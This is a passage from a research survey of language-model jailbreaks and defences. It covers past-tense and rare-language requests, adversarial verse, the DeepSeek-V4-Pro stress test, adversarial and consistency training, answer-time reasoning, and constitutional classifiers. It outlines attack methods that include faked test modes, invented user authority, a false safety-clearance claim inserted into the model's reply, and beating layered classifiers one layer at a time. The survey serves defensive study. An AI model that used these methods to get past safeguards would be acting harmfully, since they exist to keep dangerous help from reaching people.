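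Past-tense text is very common in pretraining data, so the gap must lie in how refusal generalises. Future-tense versions worked on 61% of requests, compared with 88% for past-tense versions. Part of the effect may be that questions about history are more innocent, and a stricter judge put the past-tense rate at 65%.

To counter the attack, Andriushchenko and Flammarion retrained GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mixture in which 5% of the examples were refusals of past-tense requests. The attack's success rate on requests not used in that training fell from 74% to 0%, but refusals of harmless borderline requests rose from 3% to 22%. With 2% refusals in the mixture, the attack still succeeded 24% of the time, and the model wrongly refused 6% of the borderline requests.

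### Rare languages

In 2023, it was often possible to bypass GPT-4's safety training just by translating a harmful request into a language with little text online. This worked 79% of the time, compared with under 15% for languages with plenty of online text, according to a literature review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026).

Jailbreaking in low-resource languages has since become much less effective against commercial models. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10% of requests in any of these languages, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. In 2023, GPT-3.5 had given harmful answers to 83% of such requests in Kiswahili. The new test used only 47 well-translated requests,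 so each one counts for about two percentage points.

Marx and Dunaiski also replayed 55 conversations in which people had already jailbroken a model over several messages. The replayed jailbreaks succeeded 53% to 84% of the time in English, depending on the model, and on average less often in the four African languages. The models were therefore vulnerable mainly to drawn-out conversations, and an attacker gained nothing by using a rare language.

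Small open models remain far more vulnerable to translated requests. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 385 harmful requests in 18 languages. Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse about 8% of requests in well-resourced languages such as English and Spanish, but 97% in Zulu and 100% in Yoruba. Korean has plenty of text online, but writing it in Latin letters raised its rate to 99%. These figures probably overstate the danger, because any coherent reply that was not a refusal counted as a successful attack, even if it was useless.

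Ifebi and colleagues then looked inside the models for the cause. They took the average internal state on English requests that a model refused, subtracted the average on those it answered, and scaled the difference to length 1. This gives a "refusal direction" r. If h(x) is the internal state for a prompt x, they treat refusal as a threshold:

$$\text{refuse } x \quad\text{if}\quad r^\top h(x)>\tau$$

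In all but the rarest languages, a simple classifier could tell from h(x) whether a request was harmful. In languages such as Turkish and Hindi, the information was present but often did not push the state far enough along r to trigger a refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, the information nearly disappeared in the later layers. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), which covers 23 languages and three models of similar size, also attributes the failures to models not acting on harm they detect. If this is right, developers may be able to extend refusal to many languages without first teaching the model what is harmful in each.

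### Verse and scholarly prose

Larger and newer models are still vulnerable to unusual styles. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi et al., 2025) tested 25 models from nine companies. Twenty hand-written poems containing harmful requests succeeded 62% of the time. The researchers wrote and selected those poems themselves, so their larger test is more informative. In that test, a language model turned 1,200 standard harmful requests into verse, which raised the success rate from 8% to 43%.

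The effect of verse varied widely by company. It raised the rate from 10% to 72% for DeepSeek's models and from 9% to 66% for Google's, but only from 2% to 9% for OpenAI's and from 2% to 5% for Anthropic's. This spread suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce the weakness.

In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, the same research group (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) disguised harmful requests as literary or scholarly exercises and tried them on 31 models. The original requests succeeded 3.84% of the time, and the five kinds of rewriting succeeded between 36.8% and 64.7% of the time. Anthropic's models again had the lowest attack success rate, this time 16.7%, while the rate for OpenAI's models was about 42%. The models and requests differed from those in the verse test, but the results show that doing well on poems doesn't guarantee doing well on other unfamiliar styles.

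These rewritings also give the model a demanding task, such as interpreting a text, and completing it correctly reveals the harmful answer. They therefore exploit competing objectives as well as unfamiliar style, so the 36.8% to 64.7% cannot be attributed to unusual wording alone. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) classes verse attacks mainly as mismatched generalisation and story-based attacks mainly as competing objectives, but says both mechanisms probably operate in each.

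### Ordinary rephrasing

Rewording or translating a request, which is not usually considered an attack, also affects whether a model refuses it. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave five models 370 harmful requests in the standard wording and as a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect question. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.

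On average, rewording requests made little difference and sometimes made a model safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful help on 14.9% of requests in the standard wording and on 6.5% to 14.3% in the other forms. But the requests that got harmful help varied by form, and 27.8% of all requests got it in at least one form. Across the five models, 5% to 13% of requests got a safe response in the standard wording and an unsafe one in another form.

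Random variation doesn't explain this, because when Zhou and colleagues sent the standard wording to two of the models five times with deliberate randomness turned off, no request changed from safe to unsafe. Rewording also made the models refuse 6% to 18% of 250 harmless requests that they had answered in the standard wording. A benchmark that uses one wording per request may therefore estimate average behaviour fairly well and still miss nearly half of what an attacker could obtain by trying five wordings.

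### One hundred and fifty models

The particular gaps in how refusal generalises might depend on the training data or on accidents of training. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) separated these two possibilities in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started from a public collection of models with 1 billion parameters, which has three pretraining runs for each of 25 datasets. The three runs differ in their random seed, which sets the network's starting parameters and the order of its data. They then trained two versions of each model on the same instruction and safety examples, in a different order for each version, which made 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 models.

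They then sent each model 3,212 jailbreak prompts, collected 20 answers to each, and recorded how often it failed to refuse. A model's vulnerability profile is its list of 3,212 failure rates. To compare two models, they computed the correlation r between their profiles and corrected it for the noise in rates based on only 20 answers:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\rho_b}}$$

Here ρₐ and ρ_b measure how consistently each model's answers reproduce its profile. A corrected value of 1 would mean that the two models' failure rates are perfectly correlated across prompts.

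| Two models that share | Correlation of profiles | A prompt that nearly always breaks one also nearly always breaks the other | A lead of 10 to 20 points between two attack templates reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Only the same pretraining data | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Most of the drop comes from repeating the pretraining, and also changing the data adds little. This pattern held for all 25 datasets. An attack template is reusable text into which an attacker inserts different requests. Of 91 templates, the one that worked best on a model also worked best on a second copy of the same pretraining run in 67% of pairs. When the second model came from a different run with the same data, the figure was 27%.

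Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice from its original seed, but the resulting models' weaknesses correlated at only 0.844 with each other and with the original's. Tiny differences in how graphics processors carry out the arithmetic were apparently enough to change the course of training. The researchers could always identify which of the 75 pretraining runs a model came from by its profile of weaknesses, and 50 random prompts were enough 98% of the time.

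The training data mattered much more for how often a model failed, accounting for 49% of the variation in average failure rate, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the order of the later training. But comparing two datasets using one model trained on each still ranked them in the opposite order from the full set of models 23.4% of the time.

These results limit what anyone can conclude from testing one checkpoint, a single saved version of a network. A company that tests the checkpoint it releases learns about that product, but it needs to search for jailbreaks again if it trains a replacement from scratch, even with the same data and safety training. A researcher who ranks attacks or training datasets on one checkpoint is partly measuring chance effects of that training run. Nakkiran's image attacks exploited chance effects of this kind, and they fooled one network but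 not ten others of the same design.

Much of a jailbreak's effectiveness still carries over between models. The correlation of 0.811 is high, and the best template matched 27% of the time, compared with about 1% for random choice among the 91 templates. The tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked 93% as often on a model from another run with the same data. An attacker can therefore expect many jailbreaks that worked on one model to work on the next, although the best one may change.

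The largest models had 1 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models, and all the models came from one family. The difference between the first two correlations was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion, which is too irregular to project to much larger models. More extensive safety training might also make different runs more alike. The automatic judge missed many refusals and put the average failure rate at 52.8%, which the researchers corrected to 27.8% after an audit. In their own labels for four of the models, copies of one run still agreed more closely than different runs did.

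### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and two better-defended models

In May 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) asked it for help with cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model refused every direct request, but three attacks succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every area, and the model kept nearly all of its usual ability while answering.

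One attack simulated a test mode without restrictions, another invented a user with special authority, and the third put text into the model's own reply to suggest that a safety check had already cleared the request. The researchers estimate that the attacks took 15, 45 and 150 minutes of effort. The first attack was a public jailbreak for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged. All three mainly exploit competing objectives, so the test is not direct evidence about unusual inputs, but it does show that perfect refusal of direct requests is weak evidence of resistance to attack.

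FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) compared four other models. A program combined known techniques into several hundred thousand prompts to look for "universal" jailbreaks, which work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300, and an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every area cost $58.

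FAR.AI did not include DeepSeek-V4-Pro in that comparison, so there is no comparable figure for it. The three attacks on it would all have counted as universal, however, and one took about 15 minutes of searching. Much of the two strongest models' resistance may also come from the filters and monitors around them, so their results don't show that refusal training alone now generalises well.

Standard benchmarks can hide this difference. The cloud company Ubicloud scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 93.5 out of 100 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 100 on a set of published jailbreaks. This was a small vendor's test, but anyone who saw only those scores would think the two models were almost equally secure.

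### Whether larger models are harder to attack

Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that size would not solve the problem and could make it worse, since a model that learns to read a new code also becomes open to harmful requests in it. The verse test offers some support. Bisconti and colleagues report that smaller models refuse more consistently than larger ones from the same company, but their results for the 1,200 converted requests are mixed:

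| Smaller model | Success of verse | Larger model | Success of verse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 1.5% | GPT-5 | 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | Claude Opus 4.1 | 5.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.8% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.6% | Llama 4 Maverick | 43.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 23.3% | gpt-oss-120b | 8.9% |

A model's vulnerability to such prompts depends far more on which company trained it than on its size. *JailBound* (2026) found that vulnerability did not steadily rise or fall with size. In three families of open models, a mid-sized model was more vulnerable than both smaller and larger ones.

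Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied the effect of model size more systematically, mostly with models they had trained to classify text. An attack that added a few optimised words to film reviews fooled the smallest model almost every time and the largest, with about 12 billion parameters, less than 20% of the time. On spam emails, though, one model was easier to fool than another less than a fiftieth of its size. Size helped consistently only in a test of Qwen2.5 models that had already been safety-trained.

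Larger models also needed fewer examples to benefit from adversarial training, although each example took more computing power. For every size studied, the attacker still had the advantage. If D is the computing power spent on adversarial training and A is what an attacker needs to keep the same success rate, the results roughly follow

$$A\propto D^{s},\qquad s<1$$

With s = 0.5, for example, a defender who doubles their compute forces the attacker to use only 41% more. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so attacking a large enough model might eventually take more compute than defending it, but this was not true of any model in the study.

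More favourable evidence comes from attacks that one language model writes against another. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target on 50 harmful requests. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and modelled the success rate p as

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=a+b\,\delta$$

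where δ is the attacker's capability minus the target's, and a and b are fitted for each target. Success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues predict that people will therefore find future models harder and harder to jailbreak, but also that each stronger open model will give attackers a better tool against systems already in use.

This pattern may owe as much to better safety training in newer models as to capability. Four early Llama models were much harder to jailbreak than their capability predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to heavy safety training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a counterexample in the other direction, a capable model that was vulnerable to a jailbreak anyone could copy from social media. The prediction also concerns attackers who have to outwit the target. An attacker who finds a kind of input that safety training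 missed does not need to be more capable than the target, and larger models can read more kinds of input.

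## 2023 to 2026: Defending language models in use

Developers cannot foresee every way to disguise a harmful request. They can train a model on more disguises, let it reason for longer before it answers, or put separate filters around it. These defences usually work well against attacks like the ones their designers expected. They differ in how well they handle other attacks, how many harmless requests they block and how much computation they need.

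### Adversarial training on prompts and on activations

Adversarial training is harder with text than with images. A pixel can change by any small amount, so an attacker can use the gradient to work out how to alter it, but a prompt consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), which an attacker can only swap for other tokens. R2D2, an early method for language models, searches during training for strings of tokens that make the model comply when added to a harmful request, then trains the model to refuse anyway. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports that this search took 6,558 times as much computation as ordinary refusal training.

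Their own method attacks the model's activations instead, the numbers that its layers compute as they process a prompt. Activations can change by any small amount, so projected gradient descent works on them. Write f for the layers before the attack and g for those after it. For a harmful prompt x with refusal y and harmful answer ỹ, the attacker and trainer solve

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\tilde y\big),\qquad \min_\theta\ L\big(g(f(x)+\delta^*),y\big)$$

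The attacker looks for the small change δ that makes the harmful answer most likely, and the trainer adjusts the parameters θ so that the model refuses despite it. Sheshadri and colleagues applied such changes at four layers and to the numbers that represent the input tokens. Training took nine times as much computation as ordinary refusal training. These are their results for Llama 3 8B:

| Attack | Original model | More refusal training | Refusal training with attacked activations |
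|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Another model rewords the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Optimised string of tokens | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Optimised string plus many examples of compliance | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The model's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests worded like harmful ones. On the older Llama 2, compliance with harmless requests fell from 97.6% to 96.2% with this method and to 93.8% with R2D2.

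None of the attacks in the table appeared as text in training, so some of the protection carries over to new prompts. But the researchers still found prompts by hand that jailbroke the model.

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) explains why an adversarially trained model can refuse a request accompanied by an elaborate optimised string but answer the same request in the past tense. Adversarial training covers the neighbourhood of each training prompt, and the past-tense version may be outside all these neighbourhoods. Training against stronger attacks within each neighbourhood does not fix this, because the training set has too few kinds of prompt.

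To remedy this, they generate more prompts with a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. Given a harmful answer, it writes prompts that might have led to it. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, they generated 1,000 prompts, kept the 16 that worked best on the target model, and trained on those together with attacks on the numbers that represent tokens. They report considerably higher robustness than earlier methods.

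They also prove a bound. If the training loss never exceeds M, and the diffusion model's prompts for a harmful answer differ from natural ones by at most ε on average (measured by total variation distance), then

$$|R_{\text{natural}}-R_{\text{generated}}|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

where R is the average loss under attack. With M = 1 and ε = 0.1, the two averages could differ by up to 0.2. The bound is less reassuring than it looks, because it concerns an average over natural prompts, and an attacker is free to choose an unnatural one. If the diffusion model has seen little Zulu, it will rarely generate Zulu prompts, and a low average loss could hide a complete failure in that language.

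### Consistency training

If a model correctly refuses a plain request, consistency training teaches it to give the same response when the request is disguised. In the older form of the method, the model refuses the plain request once, and developers then train it to reproduce that refusal when it sees the disguised version. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model trained this way tends to memorise the wording of its training examples.

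Their version, published in May 2026, uses two copies of the model. The student sees the disguised request x̃ and writes its own answer. The teacher, whose parameters stay fixed, sees the plain request x and computes how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's answer. For the token $y_t$ the training signal is

$$\delta_t=\log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde x)-\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

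where $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. Suppose the student begins with "Sure", to which it gave a probability of 60% and the teacher gives 1%. The difference is log 60, or about 4.1, so training makes "Sure" less likely. If the student begins with "Sorry", at 30% against the teacher's 90%, the difference is −1.1 and training makes "Sorry" more likely. Because the student keeps writing new answers, training corrects the mistakes it currently makes.

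The training data contained 100 harmful requests with disguised versions, and the test used 100 others. Han and colleagues first tried a fixed list of disguised requests. They then trained a separate attacking model against each defended model, rewarding it for harmful answers. The table gives the attacks' success rates:

| Model | Undefended, fixed list | Older method, fixed list | Older method, trained attacker | New method, fixed list | New method, trained attacker |
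|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32% | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38% | 4% | 4% | 0% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36% | 0% | near 0% | 1% | near 0% |

Most of the new method's advantage under the trained attacker comes from one model, Qwen3-4B. The new method has a clearer advantage in preserving ability. The older method reduced gpt-oss-20b to below 10% accuracy on three general tests and made it refuse many more harmless requests, while the new method preserved much of the model's ability. The new method takes more computation because the student must generate answers throughout training and the teacher must score them.

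These results are very good, but they come from small models and one style of disguise. Zero successes in 100 attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. The method depends on the teacher refusing the plain request, so it cannot teach a model to refuse requests that the teacher answers even when they are plainly worded. Developers could perhaps pair an English request with its Zulu translation, but Han and colleagues did not test this.

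### Why a fixed list of attacks overstates protection

In Han's experiment, the same undefended models failed on about 35% of the fixed list and on an average of 97% of requests under the trained attacker. The list contained attacks written earlier for other models, and many of them happened not to work on these.

If the list contains attacks a₁ to aₙ, a test on it measures

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[a_i\text{ defeats the defence}]$$

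An attacker needs only one success and can use attacks that are not on the fixed list. Developers can also bring the measured success rate to zero by training on similar attacks, which is little evidence that the model resists other attacks. On Qwen3-4B, both training methods scored 0% on the fixed list, so those scores could not be used to rank them, but the trained attacker succeeded against one of them 12% of the time.

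Han and colleagues note that in adaptive evaluations in 2025, defences that withstand a fixed set of attacks often failed against attacks designed for them. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same gap for jailbreak detectors. Researchers had found this weakness in image detectors by 2017.

Han's attacker was a model with only 7 billion parameters, trained for a fixed number of rounds. A stronger attacker might find more attacks.

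Even competent researchers get such tests wrong. Carlini (2024), in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, described an image defence, published at a leading security conference, that reached 100% accuracy on the images tested when its inventors attacked it. Changing one character in the code reversed the direction of the attack and cut accuracy to 5%. Carlini could judge a new image defence within two days, but did not think anyone knew how to do this for a language model. Nobody has a formula for "gives instructions for a bomb", and an attacker cannot follow a gradient smoothly from one word to another. Text does offer fewer possible inputs than images, which might make language models easier to defend.

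### Planted canaries

In November 2026, Jung and Szyller proposed in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* that auditors build hard cases into a model's training instead of relying on an ordinary test set. They borrowed the idea from privacy research, where auditors plant unusual records, called canaries, and check whether the trained model reveals them.

Suppose a training picture shows a cat, and another network ranks "dog" as its second most likely label. The auditor changes the label to "dog" without altering the picture, then trains the defended network as usual. If the network learns to classify the picture as a dog, the auditor looks for a small, permitted change to the picture that makes the network classify it as a cat. A robust network should keep its learned answer under such changes, even if that answer is wrong.

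Jung and Szyller relabelled 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, choosing those that seemed easiest to push into another class. A network trained with Mądry's adversarial training learned 67% of the wrong labels, and image changes of up to 8/255 reversed 91% of those. An ordinary attack of the same size succeeded on 37% of the test images that the network had classified correctly. For two other forms of adversarial training, ordinary attacks had similar success rates, 35% and 39%, but attacks on the learned wrong labels succeeded 89% and 64% of the time.

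The gap between 37% and 91% comes partly from the audit's design. The auditor picks images near a boundary and pushes them back towards their true class, which should be easier than pushing an ordinary image away from its true class. The 91% therefore does not estimate how often attackers would succeed. The audit may be more useful for comparing defences that look equal on standard tests, but this comparison is also imperfect because the networks learned different shares of the canaries, from 67% to 98%.

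All of these tests used image classifiers. One might adapt them to language models by planting a few wrong responses in the safety training and measuring how much rewording restores the right ones. Only the developer, or an auditor with access to the training data, could run such a test.

### The case for simpler objectives

A canary audit of an image classifier has a clear measure of success, because the network either returns to "cat" or does not. The 2025 position paper *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* argues that research on language models mostly lacks such measures. Jailbreak tests combine two questions, what a model should refuse and whether an attacker can make it stop refusing. Some benchmarks count copying protected text as a security failure, so a model that was never trained to avoid copying will score badly even if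 attacks have no effect on it.

Researchers also usually use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. The paper cites evidence that such judges are often little better than chance, and a commercial judge may change between studies.

The paper also points out that a useful check for attacks on image models does not work for language models. An attacker who can change an image without limits should always succeed, so if the attack fails, something is wrong with the test. Automated attacks on language models often fail even without limits, while people find jailbreaks by hand. A low success rate may therefore reflect a weak attack.

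The paper recommends testing one kind of harm at a time, using open models that others can examine, and agreeing on shared benchmarks, while accepting that researchers also need broader tests. A defence that fails a simple test is unlikely to do better where people can't agree on what counts as failure, though passing one doesn't guarantee that it will work in messier conditions.

### More reasoning at answer time

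Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and an operator can let them write more steps without retraining them. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether this extra reasoning makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack. Many of their tests had the kind of simple objective that the position paper recommends. The researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem and told it to ignore any text between two markers, where the attacker could write anything. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42 or give the correct answer plus one.

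For a given amount of effort by the attacker, the attack's success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. This also happened when the attacker hid instructions in a web page the model was reading. Neither model had been trained against these attacks. In a few cases a little more reasoning helped the attacker at first, apparently because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's pattern.

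Results were much worse for ordinary harmful requests, where an attacking model could usually succeed within a few attempts, however long the target reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. The attacker often removed the harmful intent and asked a general question that was still relevant to the original request, and answering it might not break any rule. Longer reasoning cannot settle what an unclear rule means, though it can help a model apply a rule to a strange prompt.

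Forty human attackers tested a model without knowing how much reasoning it was using. A successful attack took an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest of five reasoning settings and 22.6 at the highest. This increase is useful, but 23 attempts is still not many. The three middle settings averaged between 15.6 and 16.8 attempts, in no clear order. Attacks that had worked at other settings succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest setting and 19% at the highest.

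The protection also depends on training. An OpenAI model with vision had an error rate of 46% on images that other researchers had altered to fool Google's Bard, and the maximum amount of reasoning lowered it only to 39%. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) suggest that reasoning helps more when the attacked input resembles the training data, because a model has to understand an input before it can apply a rule to it.

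Researchers tested three related vision-language models with different amounts of adversarial training. The attacker changed an image to make the model repeat an insult written in it. The researchers then added an instruction to ignore text in the image and measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the attack is less effective. For the most heavily trained model, the instruction raised the loss after 300 steps from 12.4 to 21.1. For the moderately trained model, the loss rose only from 7.0 to 7.2. With no adversarial training, the attack succeeded despite the instruction. Answer-time reasoning therefore seems to help most in models that are already fairly robust, and least on inputs that their training covered poorly.

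Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that longer reasoning also makes smaller open models more robust, but makes them less robust if the attacker can read the intermediate steps. One likely reason is that harmful material has more places to appear in a longer text. If each paragraph of reasoning had an independent 1% chance of revealing something harmful, the chance would be about 10% for ten paragraphs and 63% for a hundred.

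An operator pays for the extra reasoning on every query, including harmless ones. An attacker may be able to get the model to reason less, although the operator can look for unusually short reasoning.

### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

A separate classifier can block a harmful exchange even if the model fails to refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its developers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is and isn't permitted. A language model without safety training uses the list to write examples of harmful and harmless exchanges. Other programs translate and reword these examples or apply known jailbreaks to them. One classifier trained on the results checks each prompt, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and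 can stop it partway through.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that would get detailed answers to all ten test questions. About 183 actively participated, together spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of their 113 reports showed the prototype answering all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product.

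An improved version, trained to detect content about chemical weapons, was far more practical. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. In an automated test that included kinds of jailbreak absent from its training, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 86% to under 5%. Detection generally improved as the developers added more kinds of rewording to the training data, which suggests that varied examples matter.

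People nevertheless found gaps in a later version with the same two-classifier design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes attacks that scattered a harmful request through a larger, harmless-looking text, so that the input classifier missed it. Other attacks told the model to replace sensitive terms with innocent ones, so that the output classifier did not flag the answer.

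The successor system checks each answer together with its prompt. It first applies a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to activations the model already computes, which adds almost no computation. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate language model trained as a classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The table compares four designs. A "high-risk" jailbreak here is one that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

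| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computation, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Linear probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

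In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the last system, testers found one high-risk jailbreak and no universal one. A service using this system would refuse about 500 of a million daily queries, while the image detector in the earlier example would have flagged 50,000.

The reduction in computation is certain, but the gain in robustness is less so. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The tests also used different questions and payments. Expert attackers outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

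### Layers that fail together

Sharma and colleagues compare their classifiers to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes seldom line up. They replayed a sample of the prompts from the prototype's test, and 14% succeeded against the safety-trained model alone, 2% when it had an input classifier, and 0.5% when it had both input and output classifiers.

Suppose that two layers each stop 99% of attacks. Write A for the event that an attack passes the first layer and B for the event that it passes the second. Then

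$$P(A\text{ and }B)=P(A)\,P(B\mid A)$$

If the layers fail independently, P(B | A) is still 1%, so 0.01% of attacks pass both. If they fail on exactly the same attacks, P(B | A) is 100% and the second layer adds nothing. With even a weak correlation of 0.1 between the two failures, about 0.11% of attacks get through, 11 times as many as under independence.

Two classifiers trained on the same examples will probably miss some of the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and their external classifier were less correlated than those of two external classifiers, and that combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks. But they measured this on jailbreaks collected earlier, and the correlation can change when an attacker searches for new ones.

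If the layers are independent on ordinary attacks, an attacker who tries prompts at random needs about 10,000 attempts to find one that passes both. An attacker who can tell which layer blocked a prompt can work on one layer at a time. It takes about 100 attempts to find a disguise that passes the input classifier. The attacker then keeps that disguise and varies the instructions for coding the answer, which takes about 100 more attempts to pass the output classifier. The total is about 200 attempts, provided that the two parts do not interfere with each other. Attackers combined disguises for the request and the answer in a similar way against Anthropic's earlier system.

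Once the attacker has a prompt that passes both layers, it may pass them every time. The layers' failures were independent on the prompts that the operator sampled, but the attacker now sends only prompts from the small set that passes both. An attacker with access to the classifiers' parameters could search for such prompts directly, as Carlini and Wagner did when they merged an image classifier and its detector into one function.

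The same problem affects an argument about long projects. Sharma and colleagues consider a weapon that takes many steps to make, where an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step. If the steps were independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for all of ten steps would be 0.6%. But a universal jailbreak makes the steps succeed together, and an attacker can ask again after a failure. This is why Anthropic's tests concentrate on universal jailbreaks.

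Layered defenses can still help by forcing attackers to use more elaborate disguises, which often make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions under normal conditions, but only 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. The gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers may find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

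### Query limits, bans and patches

An operator can also slow the search by limiting queries. The figure of one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts gives a very rough idea of how much this could help. At 100 queries a day, one account would take more than five years to make that many attempts, but a thousand accounts would take two days. The limit's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the operator controls who can open accounts.

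Banning suspicious accounts forces an attacker to keep replacing them. If every failed attempt raised a flag and an account lost access after three flags, the attacker would need about 66,000 accounts. Honest users would sometimes lose access too. At a false-flag rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 1,000 queries has about a 1.4% chance of three or more flags, if flags occur independently. For a chemist whose work triggers flags ten times as often, the chance is about 88%. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more on chemistry questions, so a service that bans accounts would need a person to review such cases.

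Neither measure stops an attacker who develops a jailbreak on another model and sends only the finished prompt. A secret classifier makes this harder because the attacker cannot practise on an exact copy.

Fast patching limits how long a jailbreak remains useful. With Constitutional Classifiers, developers can add a category to the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifier without retraining the main model. This lets them respond to new attacks, as in spam filtering. But the operator must first discover the jailbreak, and an attacker who wants weapons instructions has a strong reason to keep it secret. A patch also doesn't help if the attacker gets the instructions before it is deployed.

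All of these measures require the operator to control access to the model. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the classifiers, query limits or bans, which leaves only the defences trained into the model.

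## 2019 to 2026: Wrong goals as a separate threat

Filters, query limits and bans are defences against people who try to make a model do harm. A model could also do harm without an attacker, if it learned a goal that matched the intended one only on the training distribution. Both threats arise on inputs unlike the training data, so they are easy to confuse, but a defence against one may not work against the other.

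### Learned goals

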